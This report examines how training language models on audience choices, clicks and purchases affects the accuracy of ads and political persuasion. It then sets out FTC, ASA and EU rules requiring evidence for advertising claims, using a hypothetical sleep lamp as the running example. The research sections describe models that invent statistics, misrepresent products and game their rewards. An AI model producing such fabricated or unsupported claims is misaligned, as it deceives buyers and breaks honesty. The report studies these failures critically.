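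Misrepresentation still rose in all eight comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. The evidence is clearest for Llama trained with text feedback from demographic customers, where all three runs had a higher rate than any run of the untrained model. But larger increases in misrepresentation did not consistently accompany larger sales gains. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose with biographical customers, although its sales hardly improved, and barely changed with demographic customers, where its sales improved much more.

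Misrepresentation can't have produced most of the extra sales either. After Llama was trained on text feedback from biographical customers, GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of its pitches for misrepresentation. If all of those had won instead of half, the win rate would have risen by 1.3 points, but it rose by almost six. Better style or a better choice of selling points could explain the rest.

Real people also found the trained text more persuasive. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its win rate with simulated customers. The published significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it overstates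 the certainty somewhat. The check confirms that the training made the text more persuasive to humans, but it does not test whether they preferred the inaccurate pitches.

El and Zou tested more directly for invented statistics, but only in the study's campaign speeches and social media posts. They used GPT-4o to check whether each text included a number that was absent from its source. In one post about a bombing in Quetta, a trained model gave a death toll of 80 where the news article reported at least 78. With biographical audiences, the share of campaign speeches with a new number rose after training from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. The share of social media posts with a new number rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen after text feedback, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. With demographic audiences, there was no average rise for speeches. Training on audience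 choices can therefore increase invented numbers, but not reliably. Nobody has published the same count for the sales pitches.

Such training is easy to buy. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task. The model's win rate in sales rose by up to eight points.

### More claims, and more of them wrong

Experiments on political conversation were much larger and found bigger losses in accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with one of 19 models that argued for a set position. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations and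 rated 81% of them as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

These ratings measure whether claims were true, without reference to an evidence file. An invented claim therefore counted as accurate if it happened to be true, while honest errors counted as inaccurate.

The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to use facts and evidence in its arguments. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also made some models much less accurate. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The factual prompt therefore produced nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about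 two at most for the other prompts.

Asking for evidence can make a model less accurate, probably because the model then has to supply many facts. Once it has used the ones it can recall reliably, it has to continue with facts it recalls poorly or makes up.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness reduced accuracy less. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

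By contrast, when the researchers trained the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, a method close to rejection fine-tuning, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed. Accuracy may have risen because many of these conversations came from larger models, which tended to be more accurate than smaller ones trained the same way. A model can evidently learn from persuasive texts without becoming less accurate if those texts are accurate enough.

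An ordinary product update reduced accuracy far more than either method did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed in training, so we can't tell whether any part of it rewarded persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, a sevenfold increase. The number of claims rose fourfold while the error rate less than doubled, so an auditor who reported only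 the share of accurate claims would miss most of the increase. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.5 per conversation.

### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was closely linked to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. They found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of this density and does not itself add to persuasion. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When told to use fabricated information, Llama 3.1 405B persuaded people 0.7 points less than it did with the ordinary factual prompt, though this difference could be due to chance.

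The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants read nearly the same mixture of true and false statements. A model that invented most of its claims might have been much more or much less persuasive.

If the by-product account is right, an advertiser with enough true things to say could insist on accuracy and lose little persuasive power. Political topics such as immigration and housing offer an almost unlimited supply of facts, but the lamp has only one survey behind it. A system that favours specific claims would quickly run out of true ones about the lamp and have to invent any further numbers. Accuracy could therefore suffer more for products with little evidence than it did for political issues, though no experiment has yet compared the two.

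Later experiments confirm that the number of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders such as champion debaters. The models used the factual prompt and made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's message length and speed, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also persuaded people.

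This complicates the by-product account a little, because false claims seem to be about as persuasive as true ones. If so, a system that selects for persuasion will not favour either kind, and will produce whichever is easier.

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A system that learns from audience choices is penalised for inventing a claim only when the audience disbelieves it, and this result suggests that the penalty is very weak.

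In the 2026 results, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. So a model can make many claims without an unusual number of errors. Because all the models in the attitude experiments had the factual prompt, the comparison can't show whether that prompt still lowers accuracy as it did for GPT-4o.

An even newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, is just as persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave it the factual prompt, and it shifted opinions by 12.6 points on issues that had produced strong effects before. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI made no meaningful difference, but showing them the chatbot's instructions and its aim to persuade cut the effect by about half, to 6.3 points. The researchers studied disclosure and opinion, so the accuracy of the model's claims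 remains an open question.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about applying these figures to advertising. People who recognise an advertisement know that someone wants to sell them something, so a stream of claims may persuade them less than it persuaded participants in a political chat. A short search ad also has no room for 37 claims, although a shopping assistant does.

One of the 2026 experiments came closer to commerce because participants could give away real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Factual persuasion can change what people do with their money, at least when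 the sum is small.

### Systems trained on clicks and purchases

Large companies already use audience behaviour to train the models that write their customers' advertisements. Meta's AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues built, rewrites Facebook ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, an Alibaba system that writes product titles for a shopping platform. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's system for search ads.

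| System | Live trial | Gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | 34,849 advertisers, 10 weeks | 6.7% higher click-through rate than an earlier type of model | Not in the reward or the main results |
| CTOP | 1 million products, 2 weeks | 4.76% higher click-through rate than human-written titles; 1.11% after full deployment | Not in the training objective or the main results |
| RELATE | Size not given | 9.19% higher conversion rate than an older production model; RELATE's immediate predecessor had gained 5.25% | Partly rewarded, and measured by an automated compliance check |

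AdLlama's reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of past advertisements. On new pairs, it identified the ad with more clicks only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training AdLlama with this reward model still raised the click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The training also led advertisers using AdLlama to create 18.5% more variations of their ads.

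Jiang and colleagues found that after a certain number of training steps, AdLlama's reward kept rising while its writing became irrelevant or repetitive. To address this, they monitored a second reward model, collected a small number of human preferences, and chose a version of the model from before the decline. People notice repetition easily, but they would be less likely to notice a fluent but invented discount, particularly if they had no record of the advertiser's prices.

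CTOP learns from comparisons between generated and human-written product titles. Chen and colleagues had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, each in the style of a title that had already done well. They showed these to shoppers for two weeks alongside the human-written title. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate, the pair became a training example. Pairs with a larger gain counted for more, and a pair counted for half as much if a parallel test failed to confirm the result. The weights did not depend on whether a title was true, so one that won because it named a feature the product lacks would have counted as much as an accurate title with the same gain.

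The same study shows why a company that judges titles by clicks alone would want this training. Titles from a model with a simple prompt had a click-through rate 9.8% lower than human-written ones. After the model was trained on clicks, its titles had a higher rate than the human-written ones, and revenue per thousand views rose by about 1% after deployment.

RELATE is the only one of the three systems whose reward includes something close to accuracy. The model writes five ads for each search, and training makes each ad more likely in proportion to $(r_i-\bar r)/s$, where $r_i$ is the ad's reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. The reward includes the predicted conversion rate, the chance that someone who sees the ad will click and then do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. It also covers length and format, variety, and what Wang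 and colleagues call semantic quality, which combines relevance, correctness and the avoidance of risky claims.

Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps:

| Parts of the reward | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The above and conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The above and variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
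| The above and semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate and cut semantic quality by a quarter. Rewarding quality as well raised quality above its starting level but cut predicted conversions by about two fifths. The final system, which also penalises individual risky or overused words, recovered a few of those conversions. Its predicted conversion rate of 0.203% was still well above the starting point, and its quality score was the highest of any version. This is the best industrial evidence that optimising for sales can make ads worse in ways related to truth, and that a company can prevent much of the damage and still sell more.

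The experiment is a limited test of accuracy because its quality score combines correctness with relevance and risk, so it's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from false statements. The model also trained on the same kind of score that later measured its success, so it may partly have learned to produce whatever scores well. Baidu's compliance system, a second measure, approved 83% of ads from a version of the model trained only on examples and 94% of RELATE's, so about one in 17 of RELATE's ads still failed.

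Compliance and correctness are also easier to meet than a demand for proof. The correctness reward penalises factual errors and violations of common knowledge but, unlike some training methods described later in this report, does not require claims to be supported by the advertiser's own evidence. The claim that a lamp cuts the time to fall asleep by 37% contradicts no common knowledge, so it could pass as correct even if no one has tested the lamp.

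## American law requires evidence before the advertisement runs

A claim that could pass Baidu's correctness check, such as the lamp's 37%, can still break American law if the advertiser has no evidence for it.

The rule comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can enforce the ban through its own administrative hearings, and companies can appeal to the federal courts. Judge Srinivasan (2015), in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, set out the test in one such appeal, which concerned health claims for pomegranate juice. It involves three questions:

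1. What claims does the advertisement convey to reasonable consumers?
2. Would those claims matter to someone deciding whether to buy?
3. Is any of them false or misleading, or did the advertiser lack a reasonable basis for it beforehand?

### What the advertisement conveys, and whether it matters

The FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception says that an advertisement only has to be likely to mislead, so the agency does not need to find a customer who was misled. The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the advertisement, which rules out eccentric readings. For example, an American baker can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark.

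According to Judge Srinivasan, a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would probably take it that way. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The lamp's maker therefore can't defend "65% of users sleep better" by saying that some readers would recognise it as a survey result.

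The standard also depends on the audience. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how it would affect an ordinary member of that group. Its example is terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. If software writes one version of the lamp advertisement for interior decorators and another for people with insomnia, the FTC may hold the same sentence to a different standard in each.

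Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Puffery can lose its protection when it appears beside factual exaggerations. The seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, but the FTC found that the phrase made the rest of a grossly exaggerated advertisement more believable.

Whether a claim matters to buyers, which lawyers call materiality, is rarely in dispute. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers don't care about. It also treats claims about health, safety, cost and effectiveness as likely to be material. Both of the lamp's figures are express claims about at least one of these subjects.

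For implied claims on lesser matters, the FTC may need evidence, such as a consumer survey, that the claim matters to shoppers. A company that optimises its advertisements could produce that evidence itself. If its live test shows that shoppers buy more lamps when the copy mentions a clinical trial, the company will struggle to argue that the mention made no difference.

### A reasonable basis, held in advance

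The requirement of prior evidence dates from *Pfizer*, a 1972 FTC decision about a sunburn remedy. According to a law-review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that an advertiser without a reasonable basis for its claims would violate the FTC Act even if the product performed as advertised.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors. The FTC listed six in its 1984 statement:

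- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The factors are a way of weighing the benefits of requiring more evidence against the drawbacks. Demanding a large trial for every claim would keep some true and useful information out of advertisements, while demanding too little would let through claims that cost people money or harm their health. The maker can show that the lamp takes a standard bulb just by fitting one, but needs much more evidence to say that it improves sleep, because sleep varies from night to night and a buyer can't easily tell whether the lamp helped.

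An advertiser must have the evidence and rely on it. The FTC acknowledged that firms are unlikely to have proof of an implied claim they did not think they were making, but it expects them to anticipate reasonable interpretations of their advertisements.

The FTC usually asks a company for its evidence in a private letter and, if necessary, issues a formal demand. It may consider evidence produced after publication if this helps it evaluate what the company already had, but a company can't commission a new study to replace inadequate evidence. Later proof that the claim is true may also lead the FTC to impose a narrower order. A company that publishes machine-written copy would therefore benefit more from a dated record of the evidence behind each claim than from a file assembled after the FTC's letter arrives.

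### Claims of proof, and the pomegranate juice case

Judge Srinivasan distinguished efficacy claims, which say only that a product works, from establishment claims, which suggest scientific proof with phrases such as "clinically proven". The Pfizer factors determine the evidence needed for efficacy claims, but generally not for establishment claims. An advertiser who names a specific type of evidence must have it. One who makes a general claim such as "medically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

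For claims about health and safety, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Its orders typically define this as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The main dispute is often whether the research meets that definition, as it was in the POM Wonderful case.

POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliated firm had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred medical studies. Its advertisements cited some of the results:

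| Subject | What POM advertised | What the research showed |
|---|---|---|
| Arteries | A 30% decrease in plaque | This came from a study of 19 patients. Two randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. |
| Blood flow to the heart | A 17% improvement | Two of the three measures of blood flow showed no significant difference from placebo. |
| Prostate cancer | The level of a tumour marker took 54 months to double, up from 15 | The study had no control group, and this slowing is common after surgery or radiation, which the patients had already had. |
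| Erectile dysfunction | A 50% greater likelihood of improvement than with a placebo | The result narrowly missed statistical significance, and a better-tested questionnaire found no significant benefit. |

The FTC found that 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items claimed the products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of these conditions, and 34 of those also claimed scientific proof. POM argued that it had only reported research. The court accepted that mentioning a study does not always imply proof, but found that POM had presented its studies as convincing evidence. POM's boasts about spending millions on research added to that impression.

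Words such as "promising" and "preliminary" did not help, because the advertisements otherwise described the results as wholly positive. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed the outcome. Few marketers would want to print that, and a model rewarded for clicks would be unlikely to keep it.

POM also contested how much evidence it needed. The FTC relied on medical experts who said that only a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to the product or a comparison, could establish that a food treats or prevents these diseases. The court upheld that finding and an order barring POM from making disease claims without such a trial, but it found too little justification for the FTC's demand that POM always have at least two trials.

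POM's numbers all came from real studies, so fact-checking software that looked for one supporting source per claim would have passed them. The advertisements were deceptive because they left out larger trials and serious limitations. A claim verifier, meaning software that judges whether the evidence file supports each claim, would also need to look for contrary evidence, which it could find only if the company had put the unfavourable studies in the file.

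### The lamp's two figures

"65% of users sleep better" is an efficacy claim that doesn't mention science, so the Pfizer factors apply. A lamp is fairly harmless, and a false claim would mostly waste buyers' money, although some people with insomnia might put off seeing a doctor. A test would be cheap by medical standards, since the maker could lend its lamp to a random half of a group of volunteers and an ordinary lamp to the rest. Sleep researchers would probably expect at least this kind of test. The survey of 48 users had no comparison group, so the claim very likely fails.

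The POM ruling concerned claims about diseases, and the FTC expressly declined to say what general health claims require, so the case does not settle whether the lamp's maker needs a full randomised trial. An advertisement promising that the lamp treats insomnia would be much closer to POM's advertisements.

"Clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%" is an easier case because the maker has no clinical study. Deleting "clinically proven" would turn the line into an efficacy claim, which has a lower standard of proof, but the maker would also have to delete the number because the file contains nothing about how quickly anyone falls asleep.

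Suppose the maker then pays for three trials. A small one finds a 37% reduction, and two larger ones find no reduction. The claim now has a source, and a model with only the small trial in its prompt could cite that trial accurately. Under the reasoning in POM's case, the advertisement would still be deceptive.

### Why "the model wrote it" is no defence

The FTC can show that an advertisement is deceptive without proving that the seller intended to deceive or even knew the claim was false. Intent can still help the FTC's case. For example, if a seller meant to convey a certain message, the agency presumes that it is reasonable for consumers to understand the advertisement that way.

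The 1983 and 1984 statements do not address language models, so applying them to machine-written copy is an inference, though an easy one. A sentence generated by a model is not evidence about a lamp, and the maker would need the same proof if a freelance copywriter had invented the 37%.

A company might reply that it asked the model whether the figure was accurate and relied on the answer. That would show reliance, but experts in the field would not consider the model's answer adequate evidence. If the company had used the model to find a sound trial, the trial would have been the reasonable basis.

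The 1984 statement applies the duty to advertising agencies as well as advertisers, so an agency that passes on generated copy without checking it also risks liability. It is less clear whether a company that only supplies the writing software is liable. That depends partly on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", which covers those who give others the tools to deceive. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), one traditional use of the doctrine is against firms that give sellers deceptive marketing material. The doctrine applies less clearly to a general-purpose writing tool that sometimes invents a statistic.

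### Orders, penalties and refunds

A first violation of the general ban on deception usually leads to an order to stop. These orders can be broad. The one against POM covers every food, drug and dietary supplement the company sells, and it personally binds the company's owners and former president.

Money is harder to obtain. The main routes have different conditions, and several depend on what the company knew:

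| Situation | What the FTC must show about knowledge | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| First violation of the general ban | Nothing | None directly |
| Violation of a final order | Nothing | Civil penalties |
| Violation of a specific FTC rule | For penalties, that the company knew or should have known the rule prohibited its conduct | Civil penalties and refunds |
| Conduct that the FTC condemned in an earlier litigated case | Actual knowledge that the conduct was unlawful | Civil penalties |
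| Court action after a final order in the company's own case | That a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages |

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. The FTC set that amount in January 2025, and it was still in force in July 2026, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Penalties normally rise with inflation every January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase for all agencies. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) attributes the cancellation to a government shutdown that prevented publication of the October 2025 price index.

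An order therefore makes using a text generator riskier. If the lamp's maker were under an order and published 100 variants of the advertisement containing the 37% figure, and a court counted each variant as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. The FTC would not need to prove that anyone at the company had noticed the figure.

The FTC can also seek penalties against a company without an earlier order against it. The FTC must then show that it had already condemned the conduct in a written decision, which can't be a settlement, and that the company knew the conduct was unlawful. To establish knowledge, it sends companies a "notice of penalty offenses", which lists the prohibited conduct.

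In April 2023, the FTC (2023) sent such a notice about substantiation to roughly 670 companies that marketed over-the-counter drugs, homeopathic products, supplements or functional foods. The offences it lists include making objective claims without a reasonable basis, making health claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence, and falsely saying that science has proven a claim. The first recipients all sold health products, but the notice applies to any marketer's claims about how well a product performs. The FTC based it on 13 litigated decisions from 1974 to 2015, including POM's.

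Receiving a notice may not be enough to prove knowledge. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Notice of Penalty Offense Letters* (2021) calls the knowledge requirement a high bar and cites *Hopkins Dodge*, a case that reached an appeals court in 1988. There, the FTC had sent companies a summary of earlier decisions but lost its bid for penalties against one recipient on summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial.

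Refunds became harder to obtain in 2021, when the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) that the FTC's power to seek injunctions under section 13(b) of the Act does not include a power to seek repayment. The case concerned a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had often used section 13(b) to go straight to a federal court and ask for both an injunction and repayment. This had been its main way of recovering money for first-time violations, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) notes.

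If a company refuses to settle and has broken no specific rule, the FTC must now win an administrative case, obtain a final order and then sue again for refunds. In that second case, the FTC has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, so it might help the company to argue that an AI model wrote the claims. That argument would be weak if the company had already seen its software invent figures and kept publishing without checks.

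### What the AI cases have established so far

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies it accused of using AI or AI hype to deceive people. Most of its AI cases since then concern "AI washing", or false or unproven claims about what an AI product can do. DLA Piper counted 13 such cases between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the totals evidently depend on the definition.

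The Workado case is the most similar to that of the lamp. Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate. Guessing would be right about half the time on an even mix of human and AI text. The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Under the FTC's final order, Workado can't advertise the effectiveness of its AI detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and submit four annual compliance reports. The announced terms include no payment.

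Air AI's case nominally involved more money. The company sold business opportunities and allegedly made false promises about earnings and refunds. The FTC accused it of violating the rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, as well as the general ban. The proposed settlement, filed in 2026, includes an $18 million judgment, but the defendants have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount.

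Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay more, a total of $930,000, under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised on 27 August. The FTC alleged that they sold advertisers a nonexistent AI service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices, and that they were actually reselling email lists at a markup. DLA Piper points out that without a settlement, the FTC would have had to go through the two-stage process that *AMG* left in place.

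Three points from these cases also apply to machine-written copy. Advertisers, including small software companies, need evidence for a precise percentage when they publish it. The law also covers claims made to other businesses, which were the subject of seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count. A supplier of deceptive copy can be liable alongside the company that uses it, since the FTC charged the two smaller firms with providing Cox with misleading marketing material. All three cases ended in settlements, which show how the FTC interprets the law but bind only the companies that signed them. Decisions such as POM's show what a court will uphold.

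None of the cases that DLA Piper and Fleischaker describe is about an unproven product claim written by AI. The closest is the case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews, and the FTC vacated its order against the company in December 2025. The FTC does not need to establish who or what wrote an advertisement, so AI-written claims may still have faced enforcement in ordinary substantiation cases whose complaints do not mention AI.

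### Competitors and industry self-regulation

A rival lamp maker may have a stronger motive than the FTC to challenge the 37% figure. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets companies, but not ordinary consumers, sue over false advertising that harms their business. Courts can order the advertiser to stop running the ad and to pay damages or hand over profits.

The main difference from an FTC case is that a competitor normally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, and the advertiser's lack of evidence is not enough. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim deceives people. If the claim is literally true but misleading, the competitor usually needs evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. A rival that objected to "cuts time to fall asleep by 37%" might therefore have to pay for its own sleep study.

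The words "clinically proven" make an advertisement much easier for a rival to challenge. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), which concerned an advertisement saying that tests proved a motor oil's superiority, a federal appeals court explained that a competitor can win by showing that the tests do not prove the oil is better, without having to prove that it is no better. Since there was no clinical test of the lamp, a rival could challenge that wording without testing the lamp.

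In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court held that a claim with no support at all can count as false without further proof from the competitor. The case concerned an antacid sold as "Night Time Strength", and the manufacturer had no evidence that it worked especially well at night. Courts that follow this ruling could well treat a fabricated statistic the same way.

Companies can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), an industry body that reviews national advertising. Like the FTC, NAD expects the advertiser to provide the evidence, so a rival can challenge the 37% without paying for a study. Most of its cases come from competitors, and it recommends changes but does not award money, according to *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, published by NAD's parent organisation, BBB National Programs.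 If an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores the decision, NAD can refer the case to the FTC.

NAD has already criticised evidence much like the lamp's survey. Fleischaker lists, among the problems NAD has repeatedly found, productivity claims for AI tools that rest on users' perceptions without measurable data. If a company advertised that its software saved customers five hours a week because they said so in a questionnaire, its evidence would have the same weakness as the lamp maker's 65%. Winning at NAD would not guarantee safety from the FTC, which does not have to accept NAD's judgment.

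## British and European law make the trader produce the proof

Britain's counterpart to NAD is the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulator that advertisers fund through a levy. It can rule on an advertisement after a single complaint. Outside television and radio, it applies the CAP Code, written by its sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a regulator with legal powers, can also act against misleading claims, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine traders without going to court. In the European Union, a 2005 directive lets national authorities and courts demand evidence for factual claims.

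The ASA, the CMA and the European authorities can all make a trader prove a claim. The ASA expects the trader to have proof before publication, as American law does, while the others ask for it after a case has begun. The timing matters to a company whose software writes claims before anyone looks for evidence.

### Documents before publication

Under rule 3.7 of the CAP Code, marketers must hold documentary evidence for a claim before they distribute an advertisement or submit it for publication. The rule covers claims that consumers would probably regard as objective and that evidence could prove. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the ASA may treat the claim as misleading, so a complainant does not have to prove the claim false. The ASA judges an advertisement by its likely effect on consumers, whatever the marketer intended.

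CAP's advice gives examples of both puffery and objective claims. The ASA accepted "The most comfortable beds in the world" as opinion, because comfort varies from person to person. "The loveliest lamp you will ever own" would also count as opinion. The ASA treated Sky Mobile's "the perfect network" as an objective claim, because readers would take it to mean very high performance in several respects.

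Under the same advice, objective claims need objective evidence and consumers' reports about themselves are not enough, so the lamp's only piece of evidence is insufficient. Testimonials are not enough either. In 2015 the seller of a copper bracelet offered customers' endorsements as proof that the bracelet treated restless legs syndrome, and the ASA found them inadequate.

### From "95% agreed" to a ruling

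In January 2026 the supplement company BetterYou advertised a vitamin D mouth spray in a supermarket's food magazine. It claimed in large type that "95% agreed it delivers Vitamin D quickly and efficiently" and cited a consumer trial with 245 participants in a footnote. A complainant asked the ASA whether the claim was misleading and whether BetterYou could substantiate it.

BetterYou replied that the line reflected customers' experience, and sent the survey behind it. The participants were regular supplement users whom the researchers had screened as likely buyers. They used the spray for six weeks and then picked reasons they might buy it in future. About 233 of the 245 picked "it delivers vitamins quickly and efficiently". Their answers couldn't establish how fast the vitamins reached the blood, because users can't feel that.

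The ASA did not get as far as criticising the survey's methods. Because the advertisement also promised "fast effective nutrition absorption", the ASA decided that readers would take the headline as a claim about how quickly the body absorbs vitamin D. Only objective measurements could support that. BetterYou had sent scientific studies too, and the ASA discussed five of them:

| Study | Main reason it did not support "quickly" |
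|---|---|
| Laboratory test on pig tissue | No human participants |
| Trial with 51 people with irritable bowel syndrome | Participants took both sprays and capsules, and the trial tracked vitamin D over an extended period |
| Trial with 42 young athletes, spray against placebo | It showed a rise over 12 weeks but did not measure absorption just after use |
| Trial with 75 people, spray against capsules | The first measurement after the start came on day 3 |
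| Trial with 40 people, spray against capsules | Blood samples were 30 days apart |

In June 2026 the ASA upheld the complaint. It accepted that such sprays can raise vitamin D levels, but it had seen no evidence that they deliver the vitamin quickly. The advertisement therefore breached rule 3.7 and rule 3.1, the general ban on misleading advertising. The ASA told BetterYou not to run it again in that form, and not to claim or imply fast absorption without robust evidence.

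Natural Newsdesk's *BetterYou will challenge ASA ruling on nutrient delivery ad claim* (2026) reports that BetterYou's chief executive, Andrew Thomas, accused the ASA of having "moved the goalposts" from the survey to the science, and announced a challenge. The objection is weak, since the complaint was from the start about whether BetterYou could substantiate the claim. Thomas also thought the ASA had rejected the human trials because they were too small. Size was one of its criticisms, but a trial of thousands with blood tests a month apart would also have failed. A trial that took blood in the hours after a dose would at least have tested the claim.

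BetterYou had decent evidence for "raises vitamin D levels", but got into trouble for adding "quickly". A language model could easily make the same mistake, because the word sounds natural in an advertisement for a spray. Software that only checked whether the company had trials of vitamin D would miss the error.

### Percentages behind "clinically proven"

The lamp's other figure comes with the words "clinically proven". Two cosmetics rulings from spring 2026 show how much evidence the ASA expects from a company that uses those words.

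111SKIN advertised a face treatment as "Clinically proven To Lift The Skin By 20%". Its evidence was a dermatologist-led study in which 30 people were scored on a ten-point scale. After four weeks, the average score for the skin's "lifted aspect" had improved by 20.42%. The ASA still upheld the complaint. The study was small and had no control group, and a grader's score is subjective. The objective tests, such as those for firmness and roughness, did not show a 20% lift.

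Beiersdorf, which makes Eucerin skincare, put "CLINICALLY PROVEN" on a poster beside the promise that users could look up to five years younger. In the main study, 160 volunteers used the serum for four weeks and then estimated how much younger they looked. The ASA rejected their answers as subjective. In another Beiersdorf study, participants reported looking five years younger on average, while an objective measure of their skin's biological age fell by only one year. Both results can be right, because perceived and biological age differ. But a reader who sees "clinically proven" would probably expect something closer to the objective measurement.

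Even a survey inside a clinical study may not be enough to support a claim. *Red-faced at the regulator*, a note by the law firm CMS on a Garnier ruling, reports that 82% of participants in such a study agreed their dark spots looked less visible. The ASA considered that answer subjective too. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), accepts that consumer-use tests can support some claims about visible improvements. But the firm has traditionally advised that these tests are not clinical proof, and it reads the recent decisions as the ASA reimposing that policy.

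111SKIN lost with a real study, a real percentage and a footnote explaining both. The lamp's maker has none of these for its 37%.

### What the ASA can do to an advertiser

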